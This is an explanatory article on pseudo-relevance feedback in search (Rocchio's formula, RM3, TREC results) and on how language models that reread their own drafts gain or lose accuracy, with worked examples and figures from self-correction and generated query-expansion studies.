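# Pseudo-relevance feedback and self-generated context: when a model's first-pass output improves or corrupts its later answers

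## Rocchio's formula and pseudo-relevance feedback

Pseudo-relevance feedback is a technique from information retrieval, the field that studies how to find documents in large collections. A search system runs the user's query and treats the top results as relevant, though nobody has checked them. It then adds their characteristic words to the query and searches again. The user sees only the second list of results, which on average contains more of what they were looking for. But when the first results are off topic, the second tend to be even further off topic.

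Large language models now often do something similar. A model may write a draft and read it back before answering, or answer a tenth question with its nine earlier replies still in its input. In both cases, the later answer builds on earlier output that nobody has checked. The search version is decades older and simple enough to work through by hand.

### Documents and queries as lists of weights

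In the 1960s Gerard Salton's group built SMART, an experimental search system that later had its home at Cornell University. SMART turns every document into a list of numbers, a vector, with one position for each term in the vocabulary. The number in a position is the term's weight: zero if the document does not contain the term, larger the more the term matters to it. A query becomes a list of the same kind. To score a document, as Salton and Buckley (1990) explain in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, the system multiplies the two weights for each term and adds up the products:

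score(d, q) = d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + … + dₜqₜ

This sum is the dot product. Suppose the vocabulary has only four terms, in the order copper, mine, Chile, ore. The query "copper mine" is then (1, 1, 0, 0). A document that contains "copper" twice, "mine" twice and "ore" once is (2, 2, 0, 1), and it scores 2 + 2 = 4. The word "ore" adds nothing to the score because the query doesn't contain it.

The crudest way to weight a term is to count how often it appears in the document. Salton and Buckley multiplied this count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the term, so rarer terms get more weight. A term that appears in every document is multiplied by log 1, or zero, so it has no effect on the ranking. They also scaled the weights so that long documents would not rank higher just for being long.

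Even with good weights, a document scores zero if it shares no words with the query. A geologist's report on ore grades at an open pit may be just what the user needs, but if it never uses the words "copper" or "mine", its vector might be (0, 0, 0, 3) and its score is zero. Harman, in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*, describes this vocabulary mismatch as a long-recognised difficulty, since users often type terms that do not match the ones in most of the relevant documents. Short queries make a match less likely. In Lavrenko and Allan's *Real-time Query Expansion in Relevance Models*, four sets of news queries averaged between 2.5 and 4.9 words, while the articles averaged 237 to 290. Changing the weights of "copper" and "mine" cannot raise the ore report's score, so the query needs new words. The user will find it hard to supply them because, as Harman remarks,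 the original query was already the user's best effort.

Many current systems score documents with BM25, which adds a weight for each query word found in a document. The weight is larger for rare words, rises more and more slowly as the word repeats, and shrinks in long documents. BM25 came out of the Okapi team's work, first at City University London and then at Microsoft, as Zaragoza, Taylor and colleagues recount in *Microsoft Cambridge at TREC 2004* (2004). Dense retrieval replaces the one-position-per-word scheme with a neural network that converts each text into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that together reflect its meaning. The system compares the query's embedding with each document's, often by dot product, so two texts can match without sharing a word.

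Researchers judge the results with a few standard measures. Recall is the proportion of all relevant documents that the search retrieved, and precision is the proportion of retrieved documents that are relevant. Neither one, taken over a whole list, depends on the order of the results, but normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does. To calculate its common form, researchers assign each result a gain for its relevance, divide the gain at rank i by log₂(i + 1), add these up, and divide the total by the total for the best possible ordering. On a scale from 0 to 100, a search with a single relevant document to find scores 100 if that document comes first, 63 if it comes second and 50 if it comes third. The number in nDCG@20 means that only the top 20 results are counted.

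### Rocchio's formula

Users who cannot name the missing words can usually still recognise a good document. Relevance feedback relies on this by having a person mark some of the first results as relevant or not relevant, then using the marks to rewrite the query. J. J. Rocchio published the classic method for this rewriting in 1965, within the SMART project.

Rocchio started from the ideal case in which every relevant document in the collection is already known. A good query would give those documents a high average score and all the others a low one. Because the score is a dot product, the gap between the two average scores equals the dot product of the query and a difference vector, the average relevant document minus the average non-relevant document. Among query vectors of a given length, the one that points in the direction of the difference vector makes this gap widest, so the difference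 vector is the ideal query.

Of course anyone who knew all the relevant documents would have no need to search. In practice the system has only the handful that the user has judged, and Salton and Buckley note that experience favours keeping the original query terms as well. That gives the formula in its usual form:

q′ = α·q + β·(1/|R|)·Σr − γ·(1/|N|)·Σn

Here q is the original query and q′ is the new one. The first sum runs over the set R of documents marked relevant, and the second over the set N of documents marked non-relevant. Dividing each sum by the size of its set, |R| or |N|, gives an average. The multipliers α, β and γ control the influence of the original query, the relevant documents and the non-relevant documents, respectively. Systems commonly discard any term whose weight in q′ is negative.

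The formula changes the weights of terms already in the query and can give a positive weight to terms that had a weight of zero, which is how "ore" enters a query that never contained it. Salton and Buckley illustrate the shift with two terms, "retrieval" and "information". The query "retrieval of information" has weights (0.7, 0.3), and the user marks as relevant a document on information science with weights (0.2, 0.8). Halving both sets of weights and adding them gives a new query of (0.45, 0.55), which is much closer to that document than the old query.

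The multipliers have no single correct setting. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give 1, 0.75 and 0.15 as reasonable values, because knowing what is relevant is much more useful than knowing what is not. Early experiments also suggested that non-relevant documents were less useful. Harman describes a 1969 thesis by Eleanor Ide, again on SMART, that compared feedback from relevant documents alone with versions that also subtracted non-relevant ones. The strategies did about equally well on average, though some queries did better with subtraction and others without it.

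Rocchio's own test used a very small collection and restricted which new terms could enter the query. According to Harman, a term had to occur in at least half of the relevant documents and in more relevant documents than non-relevant ones, which excluded words that only one document happened to contain.

A document that the user has marked relevant will nearly always rank higher in the second search, because the new query now resembles it. This makes recall and precision look better even though the user has gained nothing new. Before comparing the two searches, Salton and Buckley therefore removed every document the user had already seen. This correction is unnecessary when no user looks at the first results, because moving a relevant document from rank 8 to rank 2 is then a real gain.

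### Feedback without a judge

Most people will not mark search results, and pseudo-relevance feedback (also called blind relevance feedback) does not require them to. *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), a section of a Cambridge University Press textbook, describes the method: run a normal search, assume that the top k documents are relevant, and do relevance feedback as before. The top k documents form the feedback set and replace R in Rocchio's formula.

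The non-relevant part of the formula usually goes. Nobody has marked any document as bad, and the obvious substitute, documents from very far down the list, mostly concerns subjects that would never have come near the top anyway. Lavrenko and Allan report that systems often set α and β to 1 and γ to 0. Jedidi (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, a paper written with Jimmy Lin, uses 1 and 0.75 for BM25, again with nothing subtracted. What remains is short:

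q′ = α·q + β·(average of the top k documents)

Take the copper query again, (1, 1, 0, 0), with weights of 1 and 0.75 and a feedback set of two documents. Suppose the first search puts two documents about copper mining on top, (2, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 2). Their average is (2, 1, 0, 2). Three quarters of that is (1.5, 0.75, 0, 1.5), and adding the original query gives (2.5, 1.75, 0, 1.5). Now suppose instead that the top two are mostly about Chile: (1, 2, 4, 0) and (1, 2, 2, 0). Their average is (1, 2, 3, 0), and the new query is (1.75, 2.5, 2.25, 0). Scoring three other documents by dot product under each query gives:

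| Query | Weights (copper, mine, Chile, ore) | Copper-mining document (2, 2, 0, 1) | Ore report (0, 0, 0, 3) | Chilean travel page (0, 0, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After copper-mining feedback | (2.5, 1.75, 0, 1.5) | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| After Chile feedback | (1.75, 2.5, 2.25, 0) | 8.5 | 0 | 11.25 |

The ore report, which scored zero on the original query, scores 4.5 when the top-ranked documents are good but stays at zero when they are the Chilean ones. In the Chilean case, a travel page that mentions neither copper nor mining also outranks a document about copper mines. This movement of the expanded query away from what the user wanted is called query drift. The textbook section warns of it using the same example of copper mines and Chile.

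Feedback can fail even when the documents are relevant. The two Chilean documents might both be good answers about copper mines, but they share the word "Chile", which most documents about copper mines don't contain. Feedback can also work when some of the documents are irrelevant. Suppose the top ten include seven mining documents that each use "ore" twice, and three irrelevant documents on different subjects, each using twice a word that none of the others contain. In the average, "ore" has a weight of 1.4 and each of those words only 0.2. But if all three irrelevant documents are about a ski resort at Copper Mountain, and each uses "ski" twice, then "ski" has a weight of 0.6, and the second search will start to turn up ski resorts.

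Pseudo-relevance feedback assumes that the terms shared by the top documents are the terms of relevant documents in general, including the ones that the first search missed. The top documents need not all be relevant. Averaging removes errors that differ from document to document, but not errors that the documents share, and shared errors are likely because the same query and scoring rule picked all the documents.

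How far a query drifts also depends on the feedback weight, which the multipliers alone do not determine. In the Chilean case the original query has a total weight of 2, while the feedback documents add 4.5 even after multiplication by 0.75. The user's own words therefore make up less than a third of the new query. Salton and Buckley's version of the formula divides each document by its vector length before averaging. With the same numbers, the new query becomes roughly (1.21, 1.41, 0.58, 0), and the copper-mining document outscores the travel page by 5.2 to 2.9. "Chile" is still in the query, but its weight is no longer enough to rank the travel page first.

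### RM3, the probabilistic version

Rocchio's formula treats texts as points in space, while the other main form of pseudo-relevance feedback treats them as sources of words. In *Relevance-Based Language Models* (2001), Lavrenko and Croft considered the probability of drawing each word at random from all the documents relevant to a query. They called this set of probabilities the relevance model. Estimating it from a large sample of relevant documents would mostly be a matter of counting words. When there is no such sample, they argued, the best available evidence is the query itself, because words that tend to occur together with the query's words probably come from relevant documents.

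The simplest way to turn this into numbers starts from a separate word distribution for each top-ranked document D. Write P(w|D) for the share of the document's words that are the word w, and P(Q|D) for the probability of drawing the query's words from D. Then

P(w|R) = Σ P(w|D) · P(Q|D) / Σ P(Q|D′)

where both sums run over the feedback set, which for Lavrenko and Croft was the 50 top-ranked documents. This is a weighted average, much like Rocchio's, except that a document counts in proportion to how well it fits the query. Lavrenko and Allan call that the main practical difference from Rocchio: documents further down the list have less and less influence. In practice the system also mixes a little of the whole collection's word frequencies into each P(w|D), a step that goes by the name of smoothing, so that a document missing one query word does not drop out entirely.

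Lavrenko and Croft also derived a second estimate, slightly more effective and less sensitive to the choice of documents, and they printed some of the resulting models. For the query "Rats in Space", the most likely words are "rat" and "space", followed by "shuttle", "columbia" and "brain". The last three are not in the query, but a news story on the topic could easily contain them all. The list also includes "two" and "seven" a little further down, which could appear in a story about anything.

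A relevance model by itself has no separate place for the original query. RM3 puts the query back by mixing the two distributions:

P′(w) = λ · P(w|Q) + (1 − λ) · P(w|R)

P(w|Q) is the share of the query's words that are w, and λ sets the original query's share of the new query; Jedidi uses 0.5. Because each distribution adds up to 1, a λ of 0.5 gives the user's words half of the total, however long the feedback documents are. On the Chilean documents, without smoothing, the shorter document gets about twice the weight of the longer one, since query words make up more of it. "Chile" ends up with 23 per cent of the new query, compared with 35 per cent under Rocchio's formula on raw counts, and the copper-mining document stays ahead of the travel page by dot product, 1.54 to 1.14. RM3 can still drift, since a lower λ, or a feedback set in which Chile figured even more heavily, would bring the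 travel page back to the top.

### From Croft and Harper to current collections

Feedback without the user's judgements goes back at least to Croft and Harper (1979), in *Using Probabilistic Models of Document Retrieval Without Relevance Information*. They proposed an "intermediate search" for use before anyone has judged which documents are relevant, and found it a useful substitute for a relevance-feedback search on the Cranfield collection, a standard test set of 1,400 documents. The approach had a mixed record for years afterwards. When the Cornell group set blind feedback as a class project in the early 1980s, the losses outweighed the gains on the small test collections of the time. Short documents seem to have been part of the problem. Harman suggests that collections of short documents do not provide enough terms for expansion to work, and cites one set, with about 20 index terms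 per document, on which a very wide range of expansion methods brought no improvement.

At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, many groups search the same large collection with the same topics. TREC's documents were longer than those in the old test sets and each topic had many more relevant ones, so good terms were more likely to stand out. At TREC-3, in 1994, Cornell's SMART entry treated the top 30 documents for each topic as relevant and added 500 terms and 10 phrases to the query. Average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear earlier in the ranked list, rose from 0.284 to 0.342, a gain of 20 per cent. Most of the gain came from finding more relevant documents. The system retrieved 7,267 of them across 50 topics instead of 6,531, while precision among the first five results barely changed. City University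 London's entry also used the top 30 documents but added only about 20 terms on average, and it did at least as well. The number of added terms evidently matters less than whether the weighting suits that number. Lavrenko and Allan date the wide adoption of pseudo-relevance feedback in research systems from TREC-3.

They tested relevance models on four news collections. Retrieval scores improved by between 8 and 27 per cent over the unexpanded query, but the searches took 22 to 80 times as long, mainly because the second query could contain thousands of words. When the feedback set held only the ten top-ranked documents, scores on three of the four collections fell below those of the unexpanded query. Unlike RM3, these models did not mix the original query back in, which may have made them more fragile when there were few documents to average over.

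More recent results are less favourable than the early ones. Jedidi's paper is mainly about feedback text written by language models, but it includes the plain method as a baseline on 13 collections, ranging from biomedical articles to financial questions. With BM25 and the top eight documents as the feedback set, average nDCG@20 rises modestly, from 36.5 without feedback to 37.3 with Rocchio's formula and 38.7 with RM3. Rocchio's formula raises the score on a collection of Covid-19 research from 54.6 to 58.7 but lowers it on the financial questions from 26.0 to 21.8. Results also vary within each collection, where feedback improves the scores for some queries and lowers them for others.

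Rocchio's formula carries over to dense retrieval with almost no change, since embeddings are also vectors. The new query is a weighted sum of the query's embedding and the average embedding of the feedback set. Jedidi gives the query a weight of 0.4 and the feedback 0.6. On these collections, this lowers average nDCG@20 from 30.4 to 28.5 with Contriever, a dense retriever, and from 40.4 to 36.7 with a version of Contriever trained further on labelled search data. A plain average, which weights the query the same as each of the eight documents, scores lower still, at 26.1 and 32.8. It is not known why dense retrievers gain so little from feedback. One possible reason is that an embedding cannot be trimmed the way a word list can. A BM25 system can discard common words and keep only the strongest feedback terms, at most 128 in Jedidi's experiments, whereas averaging embeddings brings in everything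 the documents contain, including the mentions of Chile.

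## How the method carries over to a model that reads its own output

A search engine that uses pseudo-relevance feedback and a language model that rereads its own drafts go through similar steps:

| Step | Pseudo-relevance feedback | Model reading its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The user's query | The user's prompt |
| First pass | A ranked list of documents | One or more sampled drafts |
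| Feedback set | The top k documents | The drafts or replies that stay in the context |
| Update | The expanded query | The prompt with that text added |
| Second pass | A second search | A second generation |

The context is all the text the model takes as input when it writes. Sampling adds some randomness, so two drafts for the same prompt can differ. As the table shows, a search engine has scored its documents and can keep the best k, while a model's drafts usually come without scores.

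### How close the match is

The match is exact when the model's text goes to a search engine. A system can ask a model to write a hypothetical document, a passage that looks like an answer to the query, and then search for real passages like it. Mackie, Chatterjee and Dalton (2023), in *Generative Relevance Feedback with Large Language Models*, put such text through nearly the same formula as RM3:

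P′(w) = β · P(w|Q) + (1 − β) · P(w|D)

Here D is the generated text, and β, like λ in RM3, is the original query's share of the new query. Only the most probable generated words enter the query. Mackie and colleagues explicitly assume that the generated text is relevant. Jedidi also treats this as ordinary pseudo-relevance feedback in which only the source of the feedback text has changed. Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, add that the method still depends on an unchecked assumption, because a model can write a fluent passage that is false or off topic.

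A model that samples several drafts and then reads them all to write one answer is doing something close to pseudo-relevance feedback. The drafts act like the top k documents, so a point that most of them share is likely to reach the final answer, and a mistake in only one of them can drop out. But the model merges the drafts itself, and no formula guarantees that it will behave like an average. If there is only one draft, k is 1 and no averaging is possible.

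Chat history only loosely resembles pseudo-relevance feedback. The earlier replies are in the context because they came first, and most of them answered other questions, as if a search engine expanded today's query with the results of yesterday's. The history also contains the user's messages, and a user who writes "no, I meant the mine in Chile" is giving relevance feedback in the original sense, where a person judges the results.

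The search papers make the comparison only for hypothetical documents. Extending it to merged drafts and chat history is an analogy that can mislead in a few places.

### New evidence and new computation

A search draws on documents that other people wrote. In the copper example, "ore" entered the query because the first search found a text about copper mining. A model's draft comes from the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) and some random choices. The draft can contain words that aren't in the prompt, but it cannot contain new evidence about the answer.

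Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality. In plain words, no amount of processing can make data more informative about something than they were to begin with. Enlarging a blurred photograph of a number plate may make it easier to read, but it can't restore digits that the camera never recorded. Write Y for the right answer, X for the prompt and D for a draft that the model wrote from X. Then, with the weights fixed,

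I(Y; X, D) = I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The prompt and the draft together reveal no more about the answer than the prompt alone.

However, the inequality is about an ideal reader, who extracts all the information in the prompt. Two numbers determine their product, so the partial products in a long multiplication add no information about it, but most people still need to write them down. A draft can help a model in the same way, by adding computation and leaving intermediate results where the second pass can use them.

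Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that, without outside information, a model that rereads its own answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right one. To test this, they had five models both revise their first answers and answer again from scratch, with ten runs of each. On 709 four-option maths questions, four of the models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two percentage points worse when it saw its first answer. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10, all five did worse when they saw their first answer. Part of that loss came from a prompt that told the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, and milder wording reduced it. In a separate run, the later GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent on the maths questions between its first and second answers.

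These results show that rereading often fails to help, but they don't show that the inequality is the reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about two points on questions about the order of events, which was a significant difference by the paper's own tests. Human annotators, working under what Tao and colleagues describe as identical conditions, improved on all three tasks. Their average on the maths questions rose from 83 to 88 per cent. They had no more outside information than the models did, so the lack of it cannot by itself explain why the models failed to improve.

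A hypothetical document written by the model adds no evidence, but this is mostly harmless when the document is used as a search query, because the second search returns real documents that supply it.

### No setting for the feedback weight

An engineer who distrusts the first results can lower β in Rocchio's formula or raise λ in RM3. A prompt has no equivalent setting, so in ordinary use nobody can fix a draft's weight at, say, 0.4. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word, calculates its weights from the text itself and recalculates them as the model writes.

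Some search systems have a similar problem because they join the generated passage to the query as one string. Jedidi describes methods that address this by repeating the query. A few repeat it a fixed number of times, and a later one adjusts the number to the length of the generated text. In a search that counts words, repetition is a feedback weight. A three-word query joined to a 147-word passage makes up 2 per cent of the result, and 49 copies of the query would make up half. Repeating the question in a prompt may change what a model writes, but no such arithmetic predicts by how much.

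The wording of the prompt also matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 models the same first answers to yes-or-no questions with five different instructions for revising them. More forceful instructions to switch answers changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), wrong solutions in the context led models towards similar errors even when the prompt flagged them as wrong.

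### A fixed collection and shared errors

A bad first search leaves the collection unchanged, so a better query can still find the geologist's ore report. The documents also come from many authors, who wrote them without knowing the query, so their mistakes are partly independent. The top results can still share an error, as the two documents about Chile did.

A model's drafts have more in common than search results do, since the same weights produced all of them. If the model misunderstands a question, it may well do so in every draft, and agreement among the drafts is then weak evidence that they are right. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing their own programs. Among the runs that never recovered, about 38 per cent reproduced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the model was given only a critique, and about 49 per cent did so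 when it was given the full history of its attempts. When models reviewed their own answers in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials-science reasoning, 56 per cent of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were unchanged.

### When a second pass raises accuracy

Whether feedback pays depends on three numbers. Let p be the first-pass accuracy, the proportion of questions that the model gets right with no earlier attempt in its context. The keep rate a is the chance that the next answer is right when the earlier one was right, and the repair rate b is the chance that it is right when the earlier one was wrong. Then

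next accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model repairs.

If a model answers 1,000 questions with a first-pass accuracy of 0.52, 520 answers are right and 480 are wrong. With b at 0.175, a value that comes from measurements in *Contextual Drag*, the second pass repairs 84 of the wrong answers. The values of a used here are illustrative. If a is 0.90, the model changes 52 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 0.55. If a is 0.80, it changes 104, and accuracy falls to 0.50. The break-even value of a is about 0.84, so a model that spoils one right answer in six is slightly less accurate after rereading its work.

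What if the model repeats the process? If a and b stay constant, accuracy stops changing once each round spoils as many answers as it repairs, that is, when p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b. Solving for p gives the long-run limit:

limit = b / (b + 1 − a)

Accuracy approaches a limit of 0.64 when a is 0.90 and 0.47 when a is 0.80. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by a − b. When a is 0.90, that factor is 0.725, so accuracy goes from 0.52 to 0.55, 0.58 and 0.59, with smaller gains each time. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. A second pass raises accuracy if p is below the limit and lowers it if p is above.

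Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published this model in the form

accuracy after t rounds = U − (a − b)ᵗ · (U − p)

where U is the limit. They call the keep rate the "confidence level" and the repair rate the "critique score", names from an earlier paper by the same group, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). That paper also found a trade-off between the two when the prompt changes, so an instruction that makes a model readier to fix wrong answers tends to make it readier to abandon right ones.

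To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured p, a and b from one round of revision, predicted the accuracy of later rounds, and then ran five rounds. They used eight models and eight datasets, but tested only some of the 64 pairings. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, to values from 0 to 100 per cent, its accuracy reached the same final value each time. An "Are you sure?" prompt made the same model's accuracy on school maths problems fall towards a limit below its starting point. They also tried an ideal checker that always keeps a right answer. This makes a equal to 1, which puts the limit at 100 per cent, and accuracy climbed towards it.

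Their set-up made constant rates more likely than they would be in a chat. The model saw only its latest answer, not the earlier ones, so for any one question, only the correctness of that answer changed between rounds. Constant rates across a whole test set are a stronger assumption, because b could fall as the model fixes the easier mistakes and the remaining wrong answers come increasingly from hard questions. For Llama3-8B, however, both rates stayed nearly constant.

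Zhang counted kept and repaired answers for 29 open-weight models. The last column below shows the limit that the formula gives for three of those sets of counts. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | First-pass accuracy | Keep rate | Repair rate | Accuracy after revision | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
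| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 80.9 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 94.6 | 35.0 | 88.2 | 87 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 98.6 | 20.7 | 87.6 | 94 |

The two Llama models correct the same proportion of their wrong answers, and the larger one keeps a far higher proportion of its right ones. Yet the smaller model gains 25 points and the larger one loses a point, because the larger model started with few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that it could make wrong. Olmo corrects a smaller proportion than either Llama model but still gains, because it makes very few right answers wrong. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

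Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that for a model to break even, the proportion of wrong answers it repairs must be p/(1 − p) times the proportion of right answers it spoils, where p is its first-pass accuracy. That multiplier is 3 when the first pass is 75 per cent accurate and 19 when it is 95 per cent accurate. So at 95 per cent, a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 will lose accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

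Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to calculate the rates at which a model spoils right answers and repairs wrong ones. Reitich uses a published result in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before reviewing its own work and 183 after. The model may have spoiled eight answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all nine of its mistakes. The totals are the same, but a way to protect right answers would be much more useful in the second case. To tell which happened, researchers have to record how each answer changed.

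### Why hard questions need a lower repair rate

In search, feedback is supposed to help least when the first results are poor. Mackie and colleagues found that on a collection of news articles, RM3 raised average precision by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale across all topics, but by only 0.8 on the hardest fifth. One might expect a model's drafts to behave the same way, helping little or even hurting on questions where the first pass is usually wrong.

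Constant rates predict the opposite. Keep b at 0.175 and a at 0.90, and change only the first-pass accuracy:

| First-pass accuracy | Next accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (hard questions) | 0.25 |
| 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 (easy questions) | 0.83 |

The hard questions gain most because nearly all the first answers are wrong, so the second pass has many to repair and few to spoil. Even with a keep rate of zero, a repair rate of 0.175 on the 90 per cent of answers that were wrong would give an accuracy of 0.16, still above the original 0.10. With the keep rate a at 0.90, a second pass would lower accuracy only if the repair rate b fell below about 0.01. So if feedback fails on hard questions, the repair rate must be lower there than elsewhere.

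Some results do look like constant rates. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested a method for checking and repairing maths solutions on 170 problems, grouped by how many of four models had solved them at the first attempt. The method raised accuracy by 28 points on the hardest group and lowered it slightly on the easiest. But the grouping explains part of this. All four models had solved every problem in the easiest group, so accuracy there could only fall, while at most one had solved each problem in the hardest group. Even fresh answers with no feedback would tend to lower accuracy in the easiest group and raise it in the hardest.

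*MatSciBench* reports less encouraging results. When five models reviewed their own answers, their accuracy fell by 2.6 per cent on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Losses would shrink this way if the rates of repairing and spoiling answers were constant, but there was no gain even on the hard questions. Either first-pass accuracy on these was still above the limit, or the repair rate had dropped, and the losses alone are not enough to determine which. Seventy per cent of the spoiled answers came from the model finding a fault in a correct solution.

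There is more direct evidence that b falls. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the task had passed than if all had failed. Reitich found a weaker version of this pattern when one model chose between two answers that another had written to a maths problem. On problems of one to three sentences, the choice corrected about 14 per cent of wrong first answers and spoiled under 1 per cent of right ones. On the longest problems, it corrected about 4 per cent and spoiled about 8, and accuracy fell from 54 to 51 per cent. Reitich picked sentence count after trying six features on the same data, so this result needs testing on new data.

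Whether a model can correct its answer may depend as much on the kind of mistake as on the question. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of those by a stronger DeepSeek model, whose mistakes were more often in how it set up the problem. Over three rounds of review, GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68 per cent, while DeepSeek's levelled off at 20 per cent after the first round. If this holds more widely, better models may make fewer mistakes but correct a smaller share of them.

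A low repair rate doesn't prove that the draft did any harm. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that the model ignores its draft and answers again. The repair rate is then 0.90 on the easy questions and 0.10 on the hard ones. Over the whole set, the keep rate is 0.82 and the repair rate is 0.18. These look like the rates of a model that is reviewing its work, but the draft has had no effect, and accuracy stays at 0.50.

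Rates measured on one mixture of questions can therefore predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, which a model solved after reading another model's solution. Rates pooled over all five levels predicted accuracy on the original mixture to within about 0.8 points. When the test contained only one level, the average error grew to 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 for rates measured separately at each level. Researchers also need to compare the repair rate with the model's clean-slate accuracy on the same questions to tell whether a draft has done harm. A repair rate of 0.10 is a serious loss if a fresh attempt would succeed half the time, but no loss if a fresh attempt would also succeed only 10% of the time.

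## Writing a draft answer to search with

Searching with a model's draft answer doesn't require a good first search. For the copper query, the model will probably write "ore" without having retrieved any documents. The draft can then add the missing word to the query even when a first search would have returned only Chilean travel pages.

### HyDE, Query2doc and generative relevance feedback

Earlier systems relied on language models trained specifically to expand queries. By late 2022, general-purpose models could expand queries from an instruction alone, and three methods from the following months set the pattern for most later work.

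Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, called their method HyDE, for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. The system asks a language model to write a paragraph that answers the user's question, and samples several versions. A dense retriever turns each version into an embedding, and does the same with the question. The average of all these embeddings is the new query:

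q′ = (q + d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Here q is the question's embedding, and d₁ to dₙ are the embeddings of the n passages. This is Rocchio's formula without the subtracted term. With eight passages, the question's embedding has a weight of 1/9 and the mean of the passage embeddings has a weight of 8/9. The retriever then returns the real documents whose embeddings have the largest dot product with q′.

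Gao and colleagues used a GPT-3 model to write the passages and Contriever to search with them. On web search questions from TREC's 2019 deep learning track, this scored 61.3 on nDCG@10, compared with 44.5 for Contriever alone and 50.6 for BM25. Contriever was trained to identify similar documents without any labelled searches, and an invented answer looks more like a document than a short question does.

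*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) applied the idea to BM25. A model writes one passage of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system joins it to five copies of the query. On the same 2019 questions, BM25's score rose from 51.2 to 66.2, while RM3, which uses retrieved documents, reached only 52.2. Searching with the passage alone scored 48.7, worse than the query alone, so the user's own words are still needed to keep the search on the subject.

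Mackie and colleagues called their method generative relevance feedback and tried it with ten kinds of generated text, from keyword lists to essays. The longer kinds worked better, especially when they resembled the documents being searched, such as invented news articles for a newspaper collection. Combining all ten generally worked best.

Generated text had its largest advantage over RM3 on the hardest fifth of the topics in a news collection, where it raised nDCG@10 by 14.5 points and RM3 barely helped. Part of this difference is expected, because these topics had the lowest search scores and so left more room for improvement by a method that doesn't depend on the first search. The survey *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pattern that the result also fits. Generated text helps queries for which the first search found little, while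 classic feedback strengthens aspects of the subject that the search had already found.

### Why a wrong passage can find the right documents

One of the Query2doc examples contains a wrong date. For the query "who sings monk theme song", the model correctly named the song, "It's a Jungle Out There", and the singer, Randy Newman, but it wrote that the television series had used the song since its premiere in 2002. The series adopted it in 2003. The relevant document gives the title and the singer but no date, so the wrong year did not change its BM25 score, although it could have raised the scores of other documents that mention 2002.

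The copper example shows how large such an error can be before it does much damage. Suppose a model writes eight passages for "copper mine", each using "copper" twice, "mine" once and "ore" twice. All eight also wrongly place the mine in Peru, and each uses the name once. With the usual weights of 1 and 0.75, the new query gives "copper" 2.5, "mine" 1.75, "ore" 1.5 and "Peru" 0.75. The copper-mining document still scores 10 and the ore report 4.5, while a travel page that uses "Peru" five times scores 3.75. If the eight passages had named eight different countries, the weight of "Peru" would have been only 0.09.

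An error does more harm when it concerns what the user wants to find. If the passage about the theme song had named the wrong singer three or four times, it would have added a rare word with a high weight, and pages about that singer would have ranked higher.

Gao and colleagues suggest that in dense retrieval, the embedding works like lossy compression. They expect the encoder to drop the invented details and keep the subject, because a few hundred numbers cannot hold every detail of a passage. But the encoder has no information about which details are invented, so if it drops them, it will probably drop true details of the same kind too.

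Scrambling the text tests more directly whether its truth matters. Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026), in *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval*, did this with SPLADE-v3, a neural retriever that represents each text as a list of weighted words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. They had a model write four kinds of text for queries on three scientific collections. All twelve combinations improved average nDCG@10, and the best kind of text on each collection improved it by 4.8, 8.9 and 9.5 per cent. They then shuffled the words of each text, or replaced the text with a count of each word in it. Scores stayed above those of the unexpanded search in all 24 comparisons, and only one was significantly lower than with the original text. Shuffling removes a text's claims but keeps its words, so most of the gain must come from the vocabulary.

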